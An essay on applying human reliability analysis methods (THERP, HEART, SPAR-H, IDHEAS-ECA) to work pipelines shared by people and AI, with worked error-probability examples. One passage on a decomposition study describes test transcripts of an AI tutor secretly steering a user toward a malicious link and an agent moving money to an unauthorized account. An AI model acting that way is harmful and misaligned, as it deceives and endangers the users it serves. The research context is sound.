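# Applying human reliability analysis to task pipelines shared by people and AI

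## What human reliability analysis is and why it might fit work shared with AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating how likely those errors are. An analyst breaks the task into steps and gives each step an error probability. The analyst then accounts for errors that someone catches in time and for failures that tend to occur together, and estimates how often the whole task will fail. Engineers developed the methods for nuclear weapons and then for nuclear power plants. The oil industry, air traffic control and other fields later adopted them.

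Much professional work follows a similar chain of steps, except that an AI system now does some of them. In a bank, for example, a language model may extract figures from a borrower's accounts and draft a credit memo, which an analyst reviews and a senior officer signs. This is a mixed pipeline, a sequence of work steps, some done by people and some by AI, that ends in one product or decision. HRA is an obvious candidate for modeling such a pipeline because it already deals with steps, error rates, checkers, and how checkers rely on one another. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a different subject, the use of AI to carry out an HRA or to watch operators for signs of overload.

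### Origins

Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, began studying human reliability in the early 1950s to learn how much human error reduced the reliability of weapon systems and their components. In November 1962, at a meeting of the Human Factors Society, the psychologist Alan Swain named the method he had developed with his colleague L. W. Rook the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The next year, Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) set out the full procedure. Swain remarked that its general steps were not basically new. They were the steps of an ordinary hardware reliability study, with people in place of hardware. Applying human reliability analysis to a pipeline shared by people and AI means also substituting an AI system for some of the people in the analysis.

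The method reached nuclear power through the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). That study was a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of equipment and people. Swain and Henry Guttmann did its human error analysis, then expanded that work into a general manual. The draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) came out the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and analysts were using it before the final version followed in August 1983. In *Research Information Letter No. 140* (1984), Minogue, then director of research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counted at least 20 American risk assessments and eight foreign ones that had used the draft.

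Dozens of methods have appeared since. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, cites a review that found 39, and regards all the later ones as refinements of THERP or attempts to repair its shortcomings. The following are among the better known:

- SLIM (1984) takes its probabilities from the judgment of experts.
- ASEP (1987) is Swain's own simplified version of THERP.
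- HEART multiplies the error rate of a generic task by factors for conditions that produce errors.
- CREAM (1998) gives the central place to cognition.
- ATHEANA (2000) concentrates on the context in which people go wrong, and on wrong actions as well as omitted ones.
- SPAR-H (2005) multiplies one of two starting error rates by eight factors for working conditions. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain its use.
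- IDHEAS-ECA, a recent method from the NRC, builds on five cognitive functions, among them detection and decision-making.

THERP is still widely used, but it is dated. In a 2022 conference talk, *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, Boring points out that the method predates digital control rooms and the spread of automation, and that it largely leaves out cognition, teamwork and decision-making. These are a large part of what a person does when reviewing a document drafted by an AI.

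### Basic terms

The Handbook defines human error as an action that falls outside the limits the system can tolerate. The term does not imply blame. A person may omit a step, do it incorrectly, out of order, too early or too late, or add something that nobody required. This definition transfers to AI fairly easily because it depends on the output and the tolerance, not on what went on inside the agent. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behavior, so by the same reasoning the model would not cover an AI system that worked against its users' aims. That system's error rate under ordinary conditions would be a poor guide to what it might do.

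**Human error probability (HEP)** is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities for it. A clerk who miscopies 6 of 2,000 figures has an HEP of 0.003 for copying. Boring puts the usual values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The term also covers estimates based on judgment, and most of the Handbook's values are either such estimates or extrapolations from related tasks.

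A **performance shaping factor (PSF)** is a condition that raises or lowers an error probability, such as time, training or the quality of an interface. Swain and Guttmann mention a toggle switch that turns a device off in the "up" position. Americans expect the opposite, so errors are likely however careful the operator is. Methods use anywhere from one PSF (usually the time available) to about 50.

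A **human failure event** is a failure of a human task that matters to the system, so the analyst enters it in the risk model. In WASH-1400, one such event was an operator's failure to reopen a valve after a monthly flush of the emergency cooling lines. With the valve shut, too little water would pass through one of the lines. Any of three mechanical faults would have had the same result, and the model handled all four causes the same way.

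An **HRA event tree** is a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step of a task, with a probability on each branch. Suppose a technician sets up test equipment and then calibrates a sensor. If setup goes wrong once in 100 times, and calibration after a correct setup goes wrong twice in 100, the probability that both succeed is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. The other three paths share the remaining 0.03. Which of them count as failures depends on the system's requirements.

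**Recovery** is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. The benefit of a check depends on when it happens as well as how reliably it catches errors, as an example in the Handbook shows. A technician takes a back-up diesel generator offline for a test every Monday and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting to reconnect it. The inspector who looks at it afterward has a 0.1 chance of not noticing. The probability of an unrecovered error is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, and such an error leaves the plant without the generator for a week. A further check on the fifth day, with a 0.05 chance of missing the problem, cuts the average outage after such an error from 168 hours to about 104. This lowers the generator's overall unavailability from this cause from 0.001 to about 0.0006.

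**Dependence** is the degree to which failure at one step changes the probability of failure at another. Swain and Guttmann imagine a technician who calibrates two gauges and has a 0.05 probability of error on each taken alone (the basic human error probability, or HEP). If a mistake on the first gauge raises the probability of a mistake on the second to 0.20 (the conditional HEP), the tasks are dependent. Both gauges will then be wrong in 1 case in 100, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 1 in 400.

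### The steps of THERP

THERP puts these pieces together in five steps, which the bank's credit memo can illustrate.

1. *Define the system failure.* The bank might choose "a signed memo misstates the borrower's debt by more than 1 percent". A different failure, such as a breach of confidentiality, needs an analysis of its own.
2. *List the human operations and how they relate to one another.* The list should include what people actually do in place of the prescribed procedure, such as comparing the draft with the extracted figures and never opening the accounts. Swain advised great caution in dropping any operation as irrelevant, because one wrong omission at this stage can make the whole analysis misleading.
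3. *Estimate the error probability of each operation.*
4. *Estimate the effect of the errors on the system.* Here the analyst draws the event tree and brings in recovery and dependence.
5. *Recommend changes and recalculate.* The bank might require a link from each figure in the memo to its page in the accounts, and then work out the failure rate again.

The analyst repeats the steps until the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone who only wants to assess an existing system can leave out the fifth step.

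### How the parts of a mixed pipeline correspond

Extraction is the easiest part of the bank's pipeline to describe in these terms. The model extracts a countable number of figures, and each is either right or wrong within a tolerance, so dividing errors by opportunities for error gives a proper error probability.

Drafting already needs a conditional probability, because a wrong debt figure from extraction will nearly always appear in the draft too, however well the model writes. The model can also add material while drafting, such as a sentence about the borrower's prospects that has no basis in the accounts. Swain and Guttmann call extraneous actions the weak link in HRA, because no analyst can anticipate all of them. Their operators had a panel with a limited number of switches. A system that produces free text has far more ways to add something, so the weakness may well be more serious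 there.

The analyst's review corresponds to recovery, and the key measure is its miss probability, the chance that the review fails to detect an error that is present. The PSFs for this step include how much time the analyst has, how long the memo is, and how easy it is to trace a figure to its source. The senior officer's signature is a second chance of recovery, but an officer who trusts the analyst may read less closely, which is an example of dependence. Similarly, an analyst who trusts the draft may check it less closely. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

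Some recent work on AI evaluation already takes this approach. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats safety as a joint property of a person and an AI, and holds that the system fails only when both miss the same hazard. In its example, a researcher finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70 percent. If their misses are independent, both will overlook 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of hazards. If the AI also misses everything the researcher misses, both will overlook 20 percent, and the assistant adds nothing. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so measuring the person and the AI separately cannot show which case applies.

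The paper also cites clinical research in which AI decision support lowered diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. If the AI introduced no new errors, a little over half of the original ones remained. This is good evidence that a second, different kind of checker can help, but the benefit depends on how the person and the AI divide the work. The paper predicts that AI will help most when it audits alongside the person. At the bank, the AI writes the draft and the analyst checks it, so an error in the draft can influence where the analyst looks.

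### Predicting, ranking and listing

Whether HRA works for a mixed pipeline depends on what the user wants from it, and different uses require different evidence. A bank might want to predict how often wrong memos go out, to rank the weak points so it can fix the worst one, or simply to list the ways a memo can go wrong.

Prediction demands the most, because someone has to compare the calculated failure rate with the rate in finished work, and low rates take many cases to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 memo in 1,000 is wrong, the bank would need to examine about 3,000 memos and find no errors. It would have to check them against the accounts, since its records don't show errors that nobody caught. This is still easier for an office than for a nuclear plant, where the events of interest are so rare that analysts have often had to rely on expert judgment. A deliberately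 pessimistic estimate can also be enough. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, from 2005, recommends only as much realism as the decision requires. If the bank could accept the result even when it assumes that reviewers miss half of all errors, it doesn't need a more exact figure.

A ranking can be right even when the estimates behind it are far off, as long as their errors are similar. Suppose an analyst estimates that AI extraction spoils 2 percent of memos and manual adjustments by staff spoil 3 percent. If both estimates are five times too low, the true figures are 10 and 15 percent, and staff adjustments are still the bigger problem. If only the AI estimate is five times too low, the order reverses. In a conventional HRA, the estimates all concern people and often come from the same tables, so a shared bias is at least plausible. A mixed pipeline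 combines figures for people and AI from quite different sources, so there is less reason to expect similar errors. Evidence for ranking would have to show that human and AI steps are in the right order relative to each other, and that fixing the top-ranked step reduces failures more than fixing another.

An analyst can list possible failures without estimating their probabilities. Boring divides HRA into modeling the task, identifying what contributes to error, and quantifying it, and he notes that an analyst can omit the last step. The appropriate test of the list is how many of the failures that later occur were on it, and whether a simpler exercise, such as asking the staff, would have found them too.

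The developers of HRA claimed that it could do more than rank options but less than predict errors precisely. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons among plants, but told users not to expect precise estimates. Minogue recommended the Handbook both for estimating the likelihood of errors and for finding problems to fix, but warned against assuming more precision than was warranted. These claims were about trained operators in a kind of plant the developers had studied for years, and later tests have raised doubts about the methods even there.

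## Breaking professional work into steps

Analysts have to identify the steps in a job before they can estimate error probabilities. In HRA, they do this with task analysis, a procedure for working out what a job demands of the people who do it. The psychologist Robert Miller and his colleagues at the American Institutes for Research developed it in the early 1950s, and Swain and Guttmann adapted it for the NRC Handbook.

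### Task analysis

The analyst first describes the task in a table with one row for each step. Each row lists the instrument or control involved, an action verb such as "flip up", and the cue for the operator to begin or stop. The analyst then identifies what the operator must notice, remember, interpret and handle at each step, and notes where these demands are likely to exceed what the operator can do.

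A step consists of inputs, mediating processes and outputs. The inputs are the signals that reach the operator, such as an alarm or a meter reading. The mediating processes are what goes on in the operator's head, including thinking, deciding and worrying. The outputs are the operator's actions. When a bank analyst reviews a credit memo, the inputs are the draft and the borrower's accounts, the mediating process is comparing them, and the output is a correction or an approval.

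An observer can see a task's inputs and outputs but must infer what happens in between, mostly by asking questions. Swain and Guttmann recommend that analysts do the task themselves, then watch experienced operators and have them slow down and explain each move, because skilled people can make even a poor design look good. They admit that operators may not know why they do something, may mislead the analyst, or may change what they do by thinking about it. An analyst can ask a language model the same questions, but should treat its answers with at least as much caution.

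An **error of omission** is failing to do all or part of a step. An **error of commission** is doing a step incorrectly. Extra actions, steps out of order and steps at the wrong time are also errors of commission, but the Handbook lists them separately because they often have different causes. Omissions are easy to list, since the analyst can go down the table and suppose each step is omitted. No comparable procedure exists for listing everything a person might do wrong.

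The analyst then enters each step in the event tree as a success or a failure. When an outcome comes in degrees, as with a valve that can stop anywhere between open and closed, the analyst adds a branch for each of the one or two intermediate positions that affect the system. Even without numbers, the tree shows every place where a single unchecked error is enough to make the system fail.

### The case for decomposition

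The main reason to split a task is that small units are easier to match to data. An analyst may find no error rates for a whole calibration job but some for reading a number off a display. Even then the match is rarely exact. If an experiment used six-digit numbers and the job involves three-digit ones, the experimental error rate is probably too high. Swain and Guttmann had never found an experiment whose conditions exactly matched those of the task they were studying. Similarly, an AI's error rate for extracting figures from clean digital tables may be too low for scanned accounts. Splitting the task also helps the analyst find the conditions that affect each part.

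The Handbook warns that analysts cannot simply add up the parts afterward, because the parts depend on one another. If a system needs only one of two neighboring valves to be open, but an operator who forgets to reopen one is certain to forget the other, the second valve gives no extra protection.

The argument for decomposition therefore has four premises: the work has identifiable steps, each step has a criterion for success, the list of possible errors is complete, and the parts can be recombined. These premises hold for a valve line-up, in which an operator sets a row of valves to the positions on a checklist. It is less clear that they hold for a tax return, a legal memo, or a job given to an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools.

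### Identifiable steps

The checklist for a valve line-up names the valves and usually gives their order. A tax form likewise supplies most of the steps in preparing a return, but it leaves out some of the work that precedes an entry, such as deciding whether a payment was income or a gift, and asking the client when the papers don't show which it was.

Work on a legal memo has familiar phases: framing the question, finding the authorities, applying them and writing up the answer, but lawyers move back and forth between them. If a new statute turns up during the research, the lawyer may have to reframe the question and start again. An analyst can represent this by repeating branches of the tree, but has to guess how many times the lawyer will go back.

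An AI agent's work is even harder to break into steps. When reconciling a month of expense claims, an agent may write a script on one run and read the receipts one by one on the next. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that HRA methods sort work into fixed task types and fixed context factors, and that anything outside these categories is difficult to include. They also expect an analysis to go out of date quickly if the system learns as it works. A model that stays fixed between releases avoids this until the next release, which may take different steps.

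Unlike a person, an agent can log every action it takes. An analyst could use the logs from several hundred runs to find the common routes and build the tree from those. If the routes vary too much, the analyst can instead use the points that every run shares, such as the instructions, permissions and finished product.

### A success criterion for each step

An engineer can calculate how much water a half-open valve lets through, which gives a basis for drawing the line between success and failure. Parts of a tax return are just as clear, such as whether a wage figure matches the employer's statement. However, two competent preparers may disagree about whether a room at home qualifies as an office. A firm could count an entry as correct if a second preparer would accept it, but then the error rate depends partly on who the second preparer is.

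A legal memo mixes the two kinds of criterion. Each case it cites either exists or does not, but its advice can be more or less sound. Extra branches help here too, such as one for a correct conclusion with weak reasoning and another for a wrong conclusion. These grades depend on judgment, so a firm should check whether two partners grade the same memos alike before using them.

There may be a clear test for an agent's finished product but not for its intermediate actions. If the agent opens the wrong file, notices, and closes it, this could count as a recovered error or as ordinary searching. It makes more sense to apply a test to actions with lasting effects, such as making a payment or deleting a record.

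### A complete list of errors

Swain and Guttmann expected even the best analyst to miss some errors of commission and some extraneous acts. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, somebody used a candle to look for air leaks and started a serious fire. But they claimed that a skilled analyst with enough time could identify most of the important tasks and most of the ways to get them wrong. That is enough for many purposes, but whatever the analyst misses will tend to make the calculated failure rate too low.

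In a valve line-up, the operator can make only a few kinds of error: skipping a valve, turning the wrong one, or leaving one in the wrong position. A tax form also limits what a preparer can enter, but the most serious omission may be income that the client never mentioned and that no document would lead the preparer to ask about. Similarly, a legal memo can omit a decisive case without leaving a visible gap. If a language model drafts the memo, it may also cite a case that doesn't exist, an error that an analyst with experience only of human associates might not think to include.

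An agent can do anything its permissions allow, so restricting them could prevent some errors. The Handbook ranks ways of keeping performance within limits. Physical barriers are at the top, such as a stop that keeps a hoist from hitting the roof even if the operator keeps pressing the button. Warnings and custom rank much lower, although custom is probably the method people rely on most. Withholding an agent's access to the payment system works like a physical barrier, whereas an instruction not to make payments is closer to a warning. Withholding access removes a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has thought of.

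### Recombining the parts

In principle, the analyst can always recombine the steps without introducing further error by making the probability on each branch conditional on everything that came before it, then multiplying along the path. The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, however.

Estimating how an error in one step affects later steps is manageable for a valve line-up, where an observer can watch many repetitions, and for much of a tax return, where the software carries a wrong entry forward predictably. It is harder for a legal memo, because a misreading of the client's question affects all the later work and few firms will have data on how. It is also harder for an AI agent, which chooses each action based on the last result and so may be doing a different kind of task altogether after an error.

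How finely the analyst splits the work can also change the estimated error probability. THERP assigns probabilities to subtasks, whereas SPAR-H, although derived from THERP, rates a whole human failure event. *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) applied SPAR-H to simulated subtasks, then merged them three at a time into a single event using four rules. In one example, the stress multipliers for the three subtasks are 5, 1 and 5. The multiplier for the whole event is 5 using the maximum or the median, about 3.7 using the average, and 25 using the product.

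With SPAR-H's starting rate of 0.001 for actions and otherwise normal conditions, the error probability for the event could range from about 0.004 to 0.025. If the three subtasks are independent and the event fails whenever any of them fails, the probability should be about 0.011, which none of the rules produces. The simulation shows that an analyst cannot apply a method designed for whole events to individual subtasks. It does not show which level is best, because Herberger and Boring did not compare their results with errors in real work.

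### Judging the work whole

The rival view is that goal-directed work has to be judged as a whole, because the value of a step depends on its purpose. Suppose a lawyer discovers that a past settlement already resolves the client's dispute, and skips the rest of the research. An event tree based on the usual steps would record several omissions, although the client got the right answer sooner. A memo can also fail as a whole even though every paragraph is accurate, if it answers a question the client didn't ask.

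Assessing finished work as a whole is practical because a firm can have experts grade 200 memos and count the bad ones, without combining estimates for separate steps. But the firm can't tell from the count alone whether to replace the model, train the reviewers or give them more time, and the count may no longer hold after any of these changes. Step estimates are more useful for such decisions, and the firm can test those estimates against the whole-product count.

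### Decomposition by cognitive function

IDHEAS takes a middle course. The NRC's *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021 and the basis of IDHEAS-ECA, first divides an important action into critical tasks, meaning those whose failure would make the whole action fail. It then describes each critical task by the mental functions it calls on, instead of splitting it into ever smaller movements. There are five of these functions, shown here with examples from the review of a credit memo:

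- **Detection** is noticing cues or gathering information. The bank analyst sees that the debt figure in the memo differs from the one in the accounts.
- **Understanding** is combining information with what one already knows to make sense of a situation. The analyst realizes that the draft has left out the borrower's leases.
- **Decision-making** covers planning, weighing options and making judgments. The analyst chooses between correcting the figure and rejecting the draft.
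- **Action execution** is carrying out the decision. The analyst enters the right figure.
- **Coordination between teams** is communication and collaboration among separate groups. The analyst's department tells the credit committee, which already has the old version.

Discussion within a single team is classified under whichever of the other functions it serves. An earlier NRC literature review, which supplied the groundwork, called the fifth function "teamwork".

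Each function consists of smaller processes. Detection starts with an idea of what to look for, followed by choosing sources, recognizing the information, verifying it, and recording it or passing it on. A reviewer who doesn't know that leases can count as debt therefore starts with an incomplete idea of what to look for.

The NRC advises analysts to split an action into as few tasks as possible at first, and to divide a task further only when the PSFs differ between its parts. They should stop at a level for which data exist, or which experts know well enough to judge. Too much detail tends to hide the context of the action, which is also the main complaint of those who want to judge work as a whole. The advice leaves much to the analyst's discretion, and the NRC lists the definition of critical tasks among the areas that need further research.

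An advantage of this approach for a legal memo is that the functions need not occur in a fixed order. A lawyer may detect, understand and decide repeatedly, and the analyst can still ask how each function could fail. It is less certain that the scheme suits an AI system. The NRC derived the functions from research on human cognition and linked them to mechanisms such as attention and working memory, which it says can hold about 7 to 11 items. A language model may also fail to mention a lease, so "detection failure" can describe its output, but the failure may not have the same causes as a person's, and the same PSFs may not make it more likely. An analyst who sees only the output may also be unable to tell whether the model missed the lease or found it and failed to see that it mattered.

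### An experiment in splitting tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested decomposition on tasks shared by people and AI. The language model GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. People could also override the other answers. The model then combined everything into a final answer. It produced an average of 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 20 percent of them to people.

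The researchers used this method, which they call subtask delegation, only on questions where the model had been least confident. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 122 test questions. The figures for people working alone are based on majority votes.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | Subtask delegation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual search (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45 | 30 | 55 |
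| Reading long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38 | 63 | 63 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50 | 33 | 8 |
| Specialist academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 17 to 100 | 75 to 86 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 35 | 38 | 30 |

Delegation worked best on factual searches. These questions often required several separate facts, such as what happened in a certain year and who took office that year. The model sent nearly half of the subtasks to people, who could look up each fact independently. The assumptions behind decomposition hold for this kind of work, and people and AI together did better than either alone.

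The other gains are weaker evidence. On the long stories, delegation scored 25 percentage points higher than unaided readers, but the model sent people only 0.5 percent of subtasks, and delegation scored no higher than the model alone. The improvement on specialist academic questions amounts to two correct answers out of 11.

Only one of the 12 answers to graduate-level science problems was correct. It was for a chemistry problem whose reactions came in a natural sequence. Most of the other problems required satisfying several constraints at once. In some cases the model answered every subtask with high confidence, asked for no help and got the final answer wrong. For some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but never listed solving the puzzle as a step.

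The results were worst on deception, where delegation got all 17 cases wrong. The task was to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided this case into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, all of which it answered itself. No subtask in either case was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so nothing prompted the people taking part to consider it. On one of the deception datasets, people working without assistance had answered all four test questions correctly.

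The study tested only one way of splitting questions, with a small model and non-specialist participants, and some of the groups were very small. It is also a harsh test of decomposition in general, because THERP requires the analyst to define the system failure before listing any steps. An analyst who had written down "the reviewer fails to notice deception" would have been unlikely to list subtasks about gardening. Xu and colleagues similarly propose telling the model what kind of question it is dealing with, so that its subtasks address whether the assistant's behavior fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. For a credit memo, the equivalent would be to add a step in which someone checks whether the finished document answers the credit committee's question.

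## How an error probability is assigned to a person and to an AI

After listing the steps, the analyst assigns each one an error probability. Ideally this would come from counting errors and opportunities for error on the job itself, but few workplaces keep such counts. HRA methods therefore start from a published rate for a general type of task and adjust it to the conditions at hand. THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA classify tasks and adjust the rates in different ways.

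### THERP

Swain and Guttmann give tables of HEPs for small actions, each with a lower and an upper bound. The bounds allow for differences among people and plants, and for uncertainty about the estimate itself. The evidence behind the figures varies a great deal, as three entries show:

| Error | HEP | Bounds | Basis |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Misreading an analog meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 | An experiment, adjusted by judgment |
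| Joining an electrical connector improperly | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 | Years of weapons assembly records |
| Writing down a number of more than three digits incorrectly | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | Mostly judgment |

The meter figure is based on an experiment in which British naval petty officers read power meters from 30 inches away and made 60 errors in 2,520 trials, a rate of 0.024. The experimenters counted any reading off by more than one digit as an error, which is a stricter standard than a power plant usually needs. Other experiments had shown that a slightly wider tolerance cuts errors about tenfold, so Swain and Guttmann reduced the rate to 0.0024, then raised it to 0.003 because some operators read meters from farther away.

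The figure for writing down numbers is based on less evidence. Skilled machinists who copied six-digit numbers from their own handwriting had an error rate of 0.004. Swain and Guttmann subtracted 0.001 for misreading, which left 0.003 for miswriting. They then lowered this to 0.001, without data to support the reduction, because the machinists were in the middle of a series of calculations and not concentrating on the copying. Many of their figures for valves also rest on judgment. They took a general rate of 0.003 for omitting a step and raised or lowered it according to the working conditions.

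Each HEP covers every error of its kind, including those that people correct at once. Someone who starts a car three times a day, with a 0.01 chance each time of holding the key upside down, will make that error about once a month but will always notice it. The analyst accounts for such corrections separately, as recovery.

The tables give no HEP for errors of judgment, meaning wrong decisions by someone who has perceived the situation correctly. This gap matters a great deal for professional work. Swain and Guttmann had too few recorded cases to estimate this probability. They also noted that investigators sometimes blame an operator's judgment when the real cause was a confusing display or a bad procedure.

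### HEART

J. C. Williams introduced HEART in the mid-1980s as a quicker method. The analyst chooses the generic task that best fits the work and takes its error rate, then lists the conditions present that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies. The formula is:

HEP = generic rate × the product, over all conditions, of [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

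A proportion of 0 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the error rate unchanged, and a proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier. Suppose an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass line in a plant that may soon close. The generic error rate for restoring or shifting a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
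| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Having to unlearn an opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudging the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The factors multiply to about 90, so the HEP is 0.27. The proportions are the analyst's judgment, and they have a large effect on the result. A second analyst who halved all five proportions would get an HEP of about 0.055. The formula also treats the conditions as independent, but an inexperienced operator is probably more likely to misjudge the risk, so the analyst may be counting part of the same weakness twice. Outsiders cannot fully check the multipliers, because Williams never released all the data behind them.

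### SPAR-H

SPAR-H starts with an error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which includes all thinking and deciding, and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight PSFs and multiplies the starting rate by the multiplier for each rating. If the available time is inadequate or the person is unfit for the task, the analyst sets the HEP to 1 without multiplying.

Multiplication can produce an impossible result. With a combined multiplier of 500, a diagnosis would have an error probability of 5. Whaley and colleagues give a correction for such cases, in which *N* is the starting rate and *M* is the combined multiplier:

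HEP = (*N* × *M*) / [*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1]

In the example, the corrected probability is 5 / 5.99, or 0.83. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, or a probability of 0.83.

Whaley and colleagues apply the correction when the plain product would exceed 1. Taken literally, this rule gives slightly worse conditions a much lower HEP. A multiplier of 99 gives an uncorrected HEP of 0.99, while a multiplier of 101 gives a corrected HEP of about 0.50. An analyst can avoid this drop by using the corrected formula throughout. The correction makes little difference at low multipliers, where a multiplier of 5, for example, gives an HEP of 0.048 instead of 0.05.

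Almost every task involves both diagnosis and action, so the analyst usually calculates an HEP for each, then adds the two and subtracts their product. Suppose a new employee at the bank has to adjust a borrower's earnings for a one-time sale of property. Low experience multiplies the diagnosis rate by 10 and the action rate by 3, and moderate complexity doubles both. The HEPs are 0.2 for diagnosis and 0.006 for action, which combine to about 0.205. The analyst should count each influence only once. If the adjustment takes longer because it is complex, that alone does not justify adding a penalty for lack of time.

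Boring and Blackman (2007) traced the sources of SPAR-H's numbers in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The starting rate for diagnosis is THERP's figure for control room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The starting rate for action comes from small tasks such as operating a switch. The table shows a poor rating for each PSF, with its multiplier for diagnosis.

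| PSF | Rating | Multiplier | Main origin |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 | THERP: diagnosing an event within 20 minutes |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | THERP: skilled staff under extreme stress |
| Complexity | High | 5 | THERP: responding to six alarms at once |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | Expert judgment |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | THERP: use of written procedures |
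| Ergonomics | Missing or misleading | 50 | THERP: a control that works the opposite way from what people expect |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded | 5 | HEART, made slightly more pessimistic |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | HEART and expert judgment |

SPAR-H also has multipliers below 1 for unusually good conditions. THERP offered no way to lower an error probability for such conditions, so SPAR-H's developers set these multipliers mostly by expert judgment. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that real PSFs may not multiply this way or act independently of one another.

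The multipliers' origins make them hard to justify in office work. A tax return can be highly complex, but there is no obvious reason its complexity should raise the error rate by the same factor as an increase from three simultaneous alarms to six. The multipliers for time come from events that operators must diagnose in minutes or hours, whereas a legal memo may take days.

### IDHEAS-ECA

The newest of the four methods appears in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. It keeps errors of thinking and acting apart from failures to finish in time. The first probability, Pc, is the sum of the error probabilities for whichever of the five cognitive functions the task requires. The second, Pt, is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The person succeeds only by avoiding both kinds of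 failure, so the overall probability is:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

The method has 20 PSFs. Three of them set the base error rates: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The others, such as training, staffing and interruptions, supply weights that adjust those rates.

To estimate Pt, the analyst describes the time needed and the time available as probability distributions. Suppose the time a bank employee needs to adjust a set of accounts is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the employee has exactly an hour. The employee will run out of time in about 2.3 percent of cases. If Pc is 0.02, the overall HEP is 1 − 0.98 × 0.977, or about 0.043. Estimating Pt and Pc separately is useful in an office because it shows whether a later deadline would help. Here it could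 remove about half of the failures, and better training might reduce the rest.

### Error rates in office work

The control room tables contain little that resembles professional office work. The machinists' rate of 0.004, or one error in 250 numbers copied, is probably the closest figure for a clerk who copies numbers by hand. It can't be used to estimate how often an accountant misclassifies an expense or a lawyer misreads a statute.

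Audits of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with answer keys for testing AI models, provide some evidence on harder work. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports physicists' checks of six benchmarks, including CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 advanced questions written by specialists in condensed matter theory. The physicists repaired 29 of the questions or their answers and discarded one more, so 60 percent had some kind of defect. Some repairs only spelled out an unstated assumption, and writing difficult test questions is an unusual task. Even so, the rate is 150 times the machinists' rate, which suggests that analysts can't start from a single rate for "office work".

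A firm can estimate its own error probabilities by having a second person redo a random sample of tasks without seeing the first result. It cannot get them from complaint records, which have the same problem that Swain and Guttmann found in the event reports filed by American nuclear plants. Those reports omitted errors that somebody had caught before they caused an event, and did not count how often people had done the task correctly.

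### What an AI's error rate measures

An AI's errors can be as easy to count as a person's, as in the bank's extraction step, but it is less clear which opportunities for error to count. Statisticians call this choosing a reference class. An HEP usually averages over many people and occasions. Copies of an AI model are identical, so its error probability averages over different tasks and over random variation between runs of the same task.

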